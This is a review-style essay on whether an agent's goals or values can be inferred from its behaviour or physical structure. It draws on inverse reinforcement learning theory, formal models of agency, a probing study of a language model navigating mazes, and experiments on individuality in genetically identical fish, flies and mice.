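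A claim can pass this test and still be false. The claim about the thermostat passes, but the air-conditioned room refutes it, because that room cooled towards 10°C with the dial set to 20°C. Someone could reply that the thermostat still valued 20°C but the air conditioner prevented it from succeeding. But then the room's temperature would no longer be evidence of what the thermostat valued. Only the dial would be, and the claim would be empty.

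## Mathematical accounts of goals and attempts to measure them

Mathematical models represent what an agent wants with a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome or action. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. For example, the task could be to work out the reward function of an agent that always chooses the left of two doors, when the left door has cheese behind it and the right door has a bell.

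Many reward functions fit this agent. It might like cheese, dislike bells or like turning left. If an experimenter swaps the cheese and the bell, and the agent knows about the swap, these reward functions predict different behavior.

| Reward function | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for cheese | Left | Right |
| −1 for the bell | Left | Right |
| 1 for turning left | Left | Left |
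| 3 for cheese and 1 for turning left | Left | Right |
| 0 for everything | Either | Either |

If the agent now goes right, turning left cannot be all it wants. If it still goes left, we can rule out every row that predicts it would go right. Further experiments distinguish more of the rows. An agent that only dislikes bells would not care whether it found cheese or an empty room. An agent that gets 3 for cheese and 1 for turning left would go right only if the chance of finding cheese there was more than one in three.

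The last row survives every experiment. If nothing is worth anything to the agent, always going left is as good as any other behaviour.

The swap is informative only if the agent has the same reward function before and after it. If we allowed the agent to want cheese before the swap and the bell afterwards, we could not tell from its going left both times whether it likes turning left. So this method cannot test whether surroundings change what an agent wants as an end, because it assumes that they do not.

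### What several environments reveal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an experimenter can learn about an agent's rewards by changing its environment. In their model, the agent moves among a fixed set of places, each with its own reward, and the environment determines where each action leads. The agent discounts a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay.

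In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a place *x*. Some of these paths pass through another place, *y*, but the agent's behavior in this maze doesn't show whether it values *y*. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent prefers *y* if *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away. If the discount factor γ is 0.8, *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what *x* is worth to the agent.

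An experimenter who could build any environment could measure every reward. She would first find the agent's favourite and least favourite places by letting it choose between staying in one place and moving to another. For each remaining place, she would then let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble gives a 70 per cent chance of the favourite, the place is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. By halving the range of possible probabilities each round, she could find the value to within a thousandth in ten rounds, and she could test all the places at once.

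Even she could not rule out that everything is worth 0. She also could not distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but these differ only in their units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

A single environment reveals much less about an agent's values. Amin and Singh simulated agents in mazes with one place worth 10, five worth 1 and ninety-four worth nothing. When the best method that used only one maze estimated these values, its largest error was more than 5.

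Another ambiguity can remain no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. We can give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every move from *s* to *s*′. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the room behind the left door and 0 everywhere else, entering the room adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward. Leaving adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 if the agent leaves one step later, so it cancels the gain from entering. If the agent stays in the room forever, it loses 1 at every step, and the discounted total of these losses is also 9, which again cancels the gain.

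The same cancellation happens on any path, because the γΦ(*s*′) from each step cancels the −Φ(*s*′) from the next. Only −Φ of the starting state is left, which the agent cannot change. So although an agent with the altered rewards may seem to love entering the left room and hate being in it, its optimal behaviour is the same as before in every environment, as long as γ stays the same.

This ambiguity depends on letting the reward depend on the state where a move ends. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), the reward depends only on the present state and the action. The added term must then use the average of Φ over the states the action might lead to, and that average changes with the environment. An addition that makes no difference in one environment will therefore usually make a difference in another, and two environments are typically enough to identify the reward.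 *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about experts who share a reward function but act in different environments. One expert in one environment is never enough to identify the reward, and the environments have to differ sufficiently.

Both papers assume that agents choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. If two doors are worth *a* and *b* to such an agent, it takes the first *e*^(*a* − *b*) times as often as the second. An agent that goes left on 73 per cent of trials therefore values the left door about 1 unit more than the right. If it always went left, its choices would not show how much more it valued the left door. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that human choices do not follow this formula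 exactly.

### Wants and mistakes

The results so far hold only if the agent chooses well or makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this condition. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. We observe only the behaviour π, so we know only that *p*(*R*) = π, and for every reward function some planner makes this true.

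An agent that always finds the cheese might want cheese and be good at getting it. It might hate cheese and always choose the action that is worst by its own preferences. Or it might want nothing and have a planner that always goes to the cheese. Observing the agent in more environments does not show which explanation is right, because all three can predict the same behaviour everywhere.

Preferring simple explanations does not exclude the last two, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also generate it, so their program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Adding a few instructions to the behaviour's program is enough to produce "wants nothing and behaves like this", so such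 empty explanations are among the simplest available. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so hating cheese and choosing badly is about as simple an explanation as loving cheese and choosing well.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones, partly because a person's biases take so much detail to describe. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include facts like that. The result about opposite wants does not depend on the conjecture, but it assumes a programming language in which simple operations such as reversing a sign are short.

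For values in the thin sense, the reversed explanation is not a serious alternative, because an agent that reliably gets to the cheese steers towards cheese, whatever we say about its planner. But the thin sense helps less with someone who misses the same train every morning. She may want to miss it, or she may want to catch it and be bad at judging time. If she catches the train after a friend gives her an alarm clock, that is some evidence that she wanted to catch it, but only if we assume she would not set the alarm otherwise. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what other people want.

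Even in what tsvibt calls the classic agent model, where one component scores possible worlds and another searches for the action leading to the highest score, inspecting the scoring component alone would not reveal what the machine pursues. The same scores would lead to the opposite behaviour if the other component searched for the lowest score instead.

### Attributing a goal and an environment together

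In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually knows the environment and tries to infer the agent's goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) treats both as unknown. It was inspired by Dennett's idea of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent.

One mathematical account describes a system only by its inputs and outputs, that is, by how likely it is to take each action after any sequence of sensor readings. An observer then attributes an imaginary environment to the system. This environment receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings, and at each step it also produces a signal for success or no success, which the system cannot see. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of producing at least one success in that environment. The attributed environment represents what the system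 supposedly believes about its surroundings, so it need not resemble the real ones.

Goal and environment cannot be separated in this framework because the success signal is one of the environment's outputs. An observer who attributes a different goal to the agent also attributes a different environment. For the agent in the hallway, going left is the best behaviour if success means cheese and the cheese is on the left, but also if success means the bell and the bell is on the left. We cannot infer the agent's goal or its beliefs about the doors from its behaviour alone, but if we knew one, we could infer the other.

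Beliefs and goals also become harder to separate over time. McGregor and colleagues describe a task in which an agent either succeeds at the first step and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y, without knowing which has happened. To succeed from then on, it must do A in X or B in Y. Even if it has a 90 per cent chance of being in X, it should do B, because in X it has already succeeded once and does not need to succeed again. Someone who saw only the later steps could therefore say that the agent was certain it was in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that an attribution can always be updated in this way, by accounting for what the system has sensed and done and assuming that it has not yet succeeded.

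They also prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is guaranteed whatever the system does, every behaviour is optimal, including a stone's. They therefore also ask which behaviours an attribution can single out as the only optimal one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they prove that these are exactly the deterministic behaviours, those that involve no chance.

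Random behaviour cannot be uniquely optimal because it amounts to a mixture of deterministic behaviours. Its chance of success is an average of theirs, so if the mixture is optimal, each behaviour in it must be optimal too. However, we can make any deterministic behaviour uniquely optimal by attributing to the agent an environment in which any departure from that behaviour makes success permanently impossible, though this does little to explain the behaviour.

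The result can fail for systems with limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits to get home, but cannot remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she takes the first, and if she never exits, she misses both. Without memory, her only optimal policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives her a one in four chance of getting home.

The framework therefore does not separate agents from everything else. It also does not identify the best of the permissible attributions, as McGregor and colleagues acknowledge. The permissible attributions depend only on how a system is disposed to respond, so physical duplicates have exactly the same ones. Physical structure thus determines which pairs of goals and environments can be attributed to a system, but there are many such pairs, and structure does not determine which is best. One could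 choose the pair whose environment most resembles the system's real surroundings, but McGregor and colleagues leave those surroundings out of the framework.

### Interpreting internal states

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assign a belief to each internal state of a machine. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot fully observe the state of the world.) They require the beliefs to update by Bayes' theorem whenever the machine receives an input. The machine must also take the best action given its beliefs and the rewards attributed to it.

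In their worked example, the machine's state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in state 1 and not state 2. If *m* is 0.5, the machine takes its second action. In the attributed world, this action leaves a 45 per cent chance of state 1. The machine then receives an input of 1 or 2. An input of 1 has a probability of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, so Bayes' theorem raises the probability of state 1 to

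0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine's own rule also changes *m* from 0.5 to 0.648. An input of 2 changes it to 0.12, again as Bayes' theorem requires.

This test is stricter about the machine's workings than a test of behaviour, because the internal states must also change in the right way. But a machine can pass it in any environment. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, but the beliefs need not be correct, and the hidden states and rewards attributed to the machine need not exist. They even allow an interpretation in which a machine with no outputs takes actions. So we can say that 0.648 works as a probability, but not what it is the probability of. State 1 could be rain, a full tank or an enemy's approach, provided the chances are the same, much as Dennett's simple thermostat could have been controlling a water tank.

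### Agents and devices

Another approach is to ask whether a system's behaviour is better described as that of a device or an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two descriptions. A device responds to inputs according to a rule, while an agent does whatever best serves a goal. They consider a thermostat borderline, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go may be unable to plan and still be easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

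Orseau and colleagues tested the idea with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and whatever is in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules for choosing moves. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional errors. They gave the device and agent hypotheses equal probability at the start and used Bayes' theorem to compare them.

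In the table below, a lower score means the hypothesis made the path more probable. Each one-point difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned when it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
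| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that went straight to a balloon was more than 900 times as likely to be an agent as a device. The triangle that took 66 steps was also classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few rules would have led there.

These odds depend on which goals the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device hypothesis scored 64.5, an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, and an agent that could change its goal scored 30.3. The path therefore counted as a device's if the observer considered only fixed goals, but as an agent's if the observer also considered changing ones. The triangle that turned at walls might also have done better as an agent if the possible goals had included staying near walls. Orseau and colleagues accept this and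 describe the resulting probability as subjective.

Their comparison avoids the empty attributions of McGregor and colleagues only because it starts with a short list of goals. Without the list, we could say of any device that its goal was to follow its rule. A preference for simple goals would count against that attribution when the rule is long, but a thermostat's rule is about as short as the goal.

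### Two evolved brains

Two agents with different internal organization can do equally well at a task. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures whose brains evolved. Blocks fall through the creature's world one at a time, drifting left or right, and the creature moves sideways to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. It has at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, each of which is either on or off. The elements are unconnected at the start of evolution. Random mutations change the wiring, and creatures that do better at the task leave more descendants.

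Albantakis ran 50 populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them reached perfect scores. In six of the 13, the brains had feedback connections, while in others signals travelled only forwards, from sensors to motors. Albantakis compared one brain of each type. Both solved the task perfectly, and she describes them as very similar in dynamics and function.

This is a clear case of multiple realization, at least for this task. Both creatures steer towards small blocks and away from large ones from every starting position. They might still behave differently with blocks of other sizes, so the example does not show that their dispositions are the same in all conditions.

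Albantakis draws a stronger conclusion. According to integrated information theory, a system is a single entity in its own right only if all its parts constrain one another. The middle elements of the brain with feedback meet this condition. The other brain does not, so she describes it as a cascade of switches with no boundary of its own. She argues that whether a goal means anything to a system depends on what the system is, not on what it does. The two brains show that behaviour cannot reveal this kind of organization, but whether having goals requires it depends on whether the theory is right. Values in the thin sense do not require it, since the brain without feedback catches every small block.

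She also raises a problem for attempts to read goals from brains. A researcher can train a program to predict from a brain's state whether a block is large or small. But the researcher chose those categories, and a successful prediction does not show that the brain uses that information.

### Whether there is an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of how directed a system is towards a goal. Among behavioural measures, they mainly criticize one by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. On this measure, a mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing it is optimizing for cheese.

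Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, every path is optimal for reaching the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals that a system cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal depends on how one models the situation.

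They also ask which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. With two mice in the maze, the best move for each can depend on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

Some of these problems arise because the observer has seen too few environments. Putting cheese in the empty maze would show whether the mouse goes to it, and replacing the cheese with bread would help distinguish a desire for cheese from hunger. Some finer distinctions will always be untested, which limits how precisely we can describe the mouse's goal but doesn't make the coarser description subjective.

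Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal measures by citing multiple realization and the role of the outside world. A mouse might learn to look for cheese by looking for something yellow, and nothing inside it would then distinguish cheese from other yellow things. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the networks.

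This conclusion seems too strong. A network's weights determine its answer to every input, so a researcher could run it on examples from both tasks and see which it classified better. Unless it did equally well on both, this would identify its task. The information was therefore probably in the weights, but the program could not extract it without examples of the tasks. This supports the more limited claim that a goal can be hard to recognize in a structure without looking at how the structure interacts with its surroundings.

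Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the model an observer uses to describe it. But relations can be objective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, yet once we have chosen, nobody's opinion affects the answer. Likewise, an observer chooses which goals and mazes to test, but how well "it is heading for the cheese" then predicts a mouse's path is a fact about the mouse and the mazes.

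### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

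On average, 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. The figure was 100 per cent on open grids and 67 per cent in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was steering towards the goal square rather than merely favouring some direction.

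Arghal and colleagues then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When a grid had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

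They recorded the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from them what was in each square of the grid. On activations from before the model began its written reasoning, the probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were, on average, less than two squares off. On 11 × 11 grids, the probe was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations.

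Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to test whether the model's wrong moves came from mistaken beliefs or a lack of direction. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the map that the probe recovered from the model. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves. Overall, the decoded maps fitted the model's moves worse than the real grids did. On the smallest grids, 90 per cent of moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 97 per cent on the real one. The researchers attribute this to the probe having to pick a single square for the goal when the activations indicate only a rough area.

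Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The accuracy of recovering the map of the grid fell from 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards. The model may have replaced information about the whole grid with information about its next step.

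As Albantakis's warning about reading brains would suggest, decoding the map doesn't show that it guides the model. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probe had worked, didn't change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. They describe these tests as preliminary and leave the causal question open.

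The goal in this study came from the prompt, which is part of the model's environment. If the prompt had marked a different square as the goal, the same weights would presumably have produced moves towards that square, so the weights alone do not determine where the model is heading. The model's activations are also part of its physical structure, and after it reads the prompt, they contain at least rough information about the goal's position.

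But the prompt did not make the useless key worth collecting. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model went towards it because keys are associated with progress in the games described in its training data. One could test this by retraining the model on games in which keys are worthless and then running it on the same grids with the same prompt.

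## Animals with the same genes in the same surroundings

The closest biologists can get to physically duplicating an animal is to breed animals with nearly identical genes and raise them in nearly identical conditions. If the animals still behave differently from one another, and the same differences appear in every test, neither their genes nor any large difference in upbringing can explain them.

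Clones differ physically because genes do not determine where every nerve fibre goes. Two clones with different preferences therefore do not disprove the claim that physical structure determines values. But researchers can check whether animals that behave differently also differ in some measurable part of the brain. Better still, they can alter that part and see whether the behaviour changes.

Many of these experiments measure how much animals move, which reveals little about what they value. Two fish could want the same food and shelter even if one swims twice as far. To show a difference in values, even in the thin sense, researchers have to find a difference in what the animals approach or avoid.

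### Fish raised alone

The Amazon molly is a small, all-female freshwater fish. A female needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but her young are genetic copies of her. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) separated some of these young on the day they were born. Each lived for seven weeks in a quarter of a 30-centimetre tank, behind sponge dividers that hid its neighbours. Other young spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four before living alone. At seven weeks, each fish swam alone in a round white tank on four different days, and a camera recorded how far it swam in five minutes.

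The researchers calculated the repeatability of these distances, which is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals. Repeatability would be 1 if each fish always swam its own characteristic distance, and 0 if the fish differed only from day to day. It was 0.35 for the 31 fish that had lived alone from birth (plausible range 0.13 to 0.52), 0.35 for the 31 fish with 7 days of company, and 0.29 for the 32 with 28 days. Isolation did not make the fish more alike, although Bierbach and colleagues had expected it to.

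This experiment measured only activity, and the researchers did not examine the fish's brains. It shows that clones can differ in lasting ways, but not that they differ in what they pursue.

*Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a preference. The researchers filmed 107 Amazon mollies for 12 hours a day during the first four weeks of life and recorded how much time each spent near a pipe that served as a refuge. Some of the fish lived in water that also flowed through the tank of a cichlid, a fish that Amazon mollies treat as a predator. Twice a week the researchers fed the cichlid a small molly of another species, so the water also carried the chemicals that injured fish release.

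Fish in the predator's water spent more time near the refuge on average, but they differed from one another about as much as the other fish did. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in refuge use, and differences between mothers for 2 per cent. For swimming speed, individuals accounted for 6 per cent of the variation and mothers for 66 per cent. But fast mothers did not have faster young, so the mothers' influence may have come through hormones, nutrients in the eggs or chemical marks on the genes.

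Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth, as does *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022). This seems well supported for swimming speed. It is less clear for refuge use, because which mother a fish had made almost no difference, and repeatability started low and rose above 0.5 only by the fourth week. The same figures could appear if the fish were nearly alike at birth and small events then made them differ. The researchers also did not look for a physical difference that might explain the fish's habits.

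### Chance in development

Clones can differ at birth because chance affects how a body grows. Random collisions between molecules partly determine whether a gene is active in a cell at a given moment, and a small fluctuation at the right time can change where a growing nerve fibre ends up.

The dorsal cluster neurons, a group of visual neurons in fruit flies, develop in this way. Each sends a fibre to the opposite side of the brain, where it ends in one of two regions, the lobula or the medulla. As they grow, the cells inhibit one another, so a cell that gets slightly ahead on one route keeps its neighbours from taking the same route. Random fluctuations determine which cell gets ahead, so the number of fibres that reach the medulla varies from 6 to 23 and often differs between the left and right sides of the same fly.

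To test whether this affects behaviour, researchers let flies walk on a platform surrounded by water, between two identical black stripes that the flies could not reach. Some flies kept to a narrow path between the stripes and others wandered widely. The differences lasted from day to day, with a correlation of about 0.75 between a fly's scores. They were not inherited, since the offspring of the straightest walkers wandered as much as the offspring of the widest wanderers. Among 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring walked straighter. The correlation was 0.67, so the wiring accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation.

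The researchers also showed that the wiring affects the behaviour. When they silenced the neurons, the flies oriented poorly and the asymmetry of their wiring no longer predicted their paths. When they made the wiring more asymmetrical, the flies oriented better. But the stripes were identical and the flies differed in how directly they walked between them, which is closer to a difference in how well they steer than in what they steer towards.

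*Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such differences last when the surroundings change. The researchers tested 400 flies in a round arena and a Y-shaped maze, at 23°C and 32°C, in the light and in the dark. Flies were more active in the heat, but the fastest flies tended to remain the fastest. The correlation for walking speed was about 0.8 when the temperature or the lighting changed, but only 0.09 between the round arena and the maze. For keeping away from the centre, which the researchers treat as a sign of anxiety, the correlations were about 0.7 and 0.03. The share of time a fly spent walking was the only measure that stayed somewhat consistent between the arena and the maze.

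Keeping away from the centre looks like a preference for edges. The shape of the maze may explain why it did not carry over, because every part of a narrow arm is close to a wall. But the researchers also compared two arenas that showed the same stripes under different kinds of lamp, and how much a fly avoided the centre of one did not predict how much it avoided the centre of the other. "This fly prefers edges" therefore describes a tendency that appears in one arena and may disappear in the next, which is narrower than a value in the thin sense.

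### Small differences that grow

Luck after birth can also separate animals that start out alike. The radio station WHCP (2025) reported on an experiment with genetically identical mice by Michael Sheehan of Cornell University and colleagues. A male might happen to win a fight with his twin over food, which helps him grow bigger and makes him more likely to win the next fight. Suppose the twins start with equal chances, and each win raises the winner's chance in the next fight by 10 percentage points. The winner of the first fight then has a 42 per cent chance of winning the next two as well (0.6 × 0.7), compared with 25 per cent if earlier fights made no difference.

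Sheehan's team found that male mice soon divided into those with access to resources and those without, while females, who compete less, stayed much the same. The mice differed in what they could get, but they may all have wanted the same things.

Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* is an annotated reprint of a 2013 paper on 40 inbred female mice that shared one large, complicated enclosure for three months. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers calculated each mouse's "roaming entropy", which is lowest for a mouse that stays in one place and highest for one that divides its time evenly among all the antennas. They added up each mouse's scores over four 24-day periods. The variance of these totals among the mice was 22 times as large at the end as after the first period.

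Much of that increase comes from adding up scores over time. If every mouse had repeated its first score, each total would have quadrupled and the variance, which depends on squared differences, would have grown 16-fold. The mice's early scores did not reliably predict how fast their totals rose later, which is better evidence that the mice became more different from one another. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (2023) tracked 38 mice in a similar enclosure for 12 weeks. Fifteen kept roaming about as widely as before, fifteen narrowed their range, six widened it and two were hard to classify.

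In the 2013 experiment, mice that roamed more widely grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. The total amount of movement did not predict the number of new neurons. It is unclear whether roaming makes neurons grow, new neurons make mice roam, or something else causes both. The 2022 review *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* still treated the causal role of the neurons as an open question.

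*New neurons flatten social hierarchies* (2026) provides some evidence that new neurons contribute to the divergence. In the experiment, 37 mice that lacked a gene needed for producing new neurons in adulthood lived with 44 normal mice for 85 days. The normal mice came to differ in how widely they roamed, but the mice without the gene did not. However, lacking the gene also reduces new neurons outside the hippocampus, so the experiment does not show which ones matter. It also compared how much each group diverged, so it does not show whether a particular mouse roams widely because it has many new neurons. All these experiments measured exploration, and none gave the mice a choice that would reveal a difference in what they wanted.

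Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, did measure a choice. They tested 64 nearly identical fruit flies from each of 88 strains in a Y-shaped maze with one green arm and two blue ones. Half of the flies received a mild shock whenever they were in the green arm. These flies spent 23.3 per cent of their time there, compared with 29.9 per cent for the rest.

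The arm a fly happened to start in affected its later behavior. A fly that started in the green arm felt a shock within the first second, while one that started in a blue arm felt nothing until it first walked into the green arm. After that, the same rule applied to both. The effect of the starting position soon faded among flies that received no shocks, but it was still detectable after 50 choices among those that learned.

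Learning nevertheless explained less of the variation than the flies' existing differences did. Manna and colleagues built computer models of the flies, leaving out one factor at a time. Without learning, the simulated flies still behaved much like real ones, but a model in which all the flies of a strain began with the same tendencies matched real flies poorly. In a commentary on the experiment, *How experience shapes individuality*, Hassan (2026) emphasises that the two sources of difference interact, because a fly's initial bias affects what it later learns.

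The shocked flies avoided green to avoid shocks, so they could all have had the same goal and differed only in how quickly they learned to achieve it. The researchers followed the flies for only 20 minutes and did not examine their brains, so it is unclear whether the differences last or what their physical basis is.

### Giving two animals the same environment

All these experiments depend on keeping the animals' surroundings alike, which is difficult even in a laboratory. Two mice in one enclosure cannot have exactly the same surroundings, because each mouse is part of the other's. If one is bold and the other timid, only the timid one has a bold companion. Their surroundings also become more different as the mice themselves do.

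*Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher et al., 2018) compared 40 inbred mice in a large, varied enclosure with 40 in standard cages. The mice in the enclosure, which had more ways to lead different lives, became more different from one another, though only in some traits.

Animals raised alone still have different surroundings. Bierbach and colleagues let water pass through the sponge between their fish, partly because fish that grow up without any contact can develop abnormally. Amazon mollies recognise relatives by smell, so each fish may have smelled something slightly different. Live food also spreads unevenly through a tank. Mammals cannot be isolated from birth because the young need a mother. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* (2026) found that ordinary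 differences in how inbred mice cared for their pups were associated with differences in the pups' behaviour and in their new neurons. Pups whose mothers spent less time in the nest varied more, perhaps because they ventured out more and encountered different things.

An animal that can move also selects some of its own experiences. A fly with a slight initial preference for blue gets fewer shocks than its twin, and what it learns then changes its brain. The two flies now differ in both structure and history, and no one can tell from the result alone how much each contributed. (Researchers who study human twins usually count all such leftover differences, including chance in development, as "nonshared environment".) To give two flies the same experiences, an experimenter has to take away their control over what happens to them.

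### Which of two smells a fly avoids

In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) measured both the smell preferences and the brains of nearly identical fruit flies. They put each fly alone in a tunnel 5 centimetres long. For three minutes, one unpleasant smell flowed in at one end and a different unpleasant smell at the other. The researchers adjusted the strength of the smells so that flies on average divided their time equally between the ends, but individual flies favoured one end or the other.

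Within three hours, the team opened each fly's head and used a microscope to watch its neurons respond to a range of smells. Receptor neurons in the antennae detect smells and pass signals to projection neurons, which carry them deeper into the brain. The two kinds of neuron meet in about 50 ball-shaped clusters, each handling one type of receptor. The team measured five of them.

The responses of the projection neurons predicted which smell a fly had avoided, but those of the receptor neurons did not. In an initial group of 47 flies, a formula based on the projection neurons' responses accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in preference. The researchers applied the same formula to 22 new flies, tested several weeks later, and it accounted for 31 per cent. Over all 69 flies, it accounted for 20 per cent. Most of the formula's success came from comparing two clusters, since flies with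 a stronger response in one than in the other tended to prefer a particular smell.

The smells in the tunnel might have changed the neurons, which would then have reflected what a fly had smelled and not what it preferred. To test this, Churgin and colleagues gave new flies the same smells at the same times as earlier flies had met them. They sent each smell into both ends of the tunnel, so a new fly could not change what it smelled by walking to the other end. The formula could not predict from the neurons of 27 such flies what they had smelled.

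The individual differences appeared in the projection neurons but not in the receptor neurons, so the researchers looked at the connections between the two. The density of a protein that helps receptor neurons release their signals accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in preference among 53 flies. This evidence is weaker, because the link could easily have been a coincidence in the 31 flies that the researchers had not used to build the formula.

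These percentages are low partly because the preference is unsteady. A fly's score in one test accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in its score three hours later, so no measurement of the brain could have predicted the scores very accurately. The researchers estimate that without this noise the projection neurons would account for 46 per cent of the variation, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 90 per cent.

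The experiment also leaves the causes uncertain. Nobody strengthened or weakened the connections in a living fly to see whether its preference changed, as researchers did with the visual neurons. Churgin and colleagues instead simulated 3,062 neurons, using a map of one fly's brain. Random variation in the receptor neurons or their connections produced patterns like those in real flies, but varying another type of neuron did not. This supports their view of where the differences arise, but the simulation did not include behaviour. The source of the random variation is also unknown. The researchers mention possibilities ranging from the random motion of molecules to how full the food vials were, so even here they could not fully separate chance in development from small differences in surroundings.

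Even so, researchers have traced this preference, at least in part, to a structure they can measure, as one would expect if structure fixes preferences. Flies with the same genes and the same kind of upbringing favoured different smells, and two small parts of their brains also responded differently. The support is limited because, if researchers had found no difference, a defender of the claim could have said that the difference lay in one of the many parts nobody had measured.

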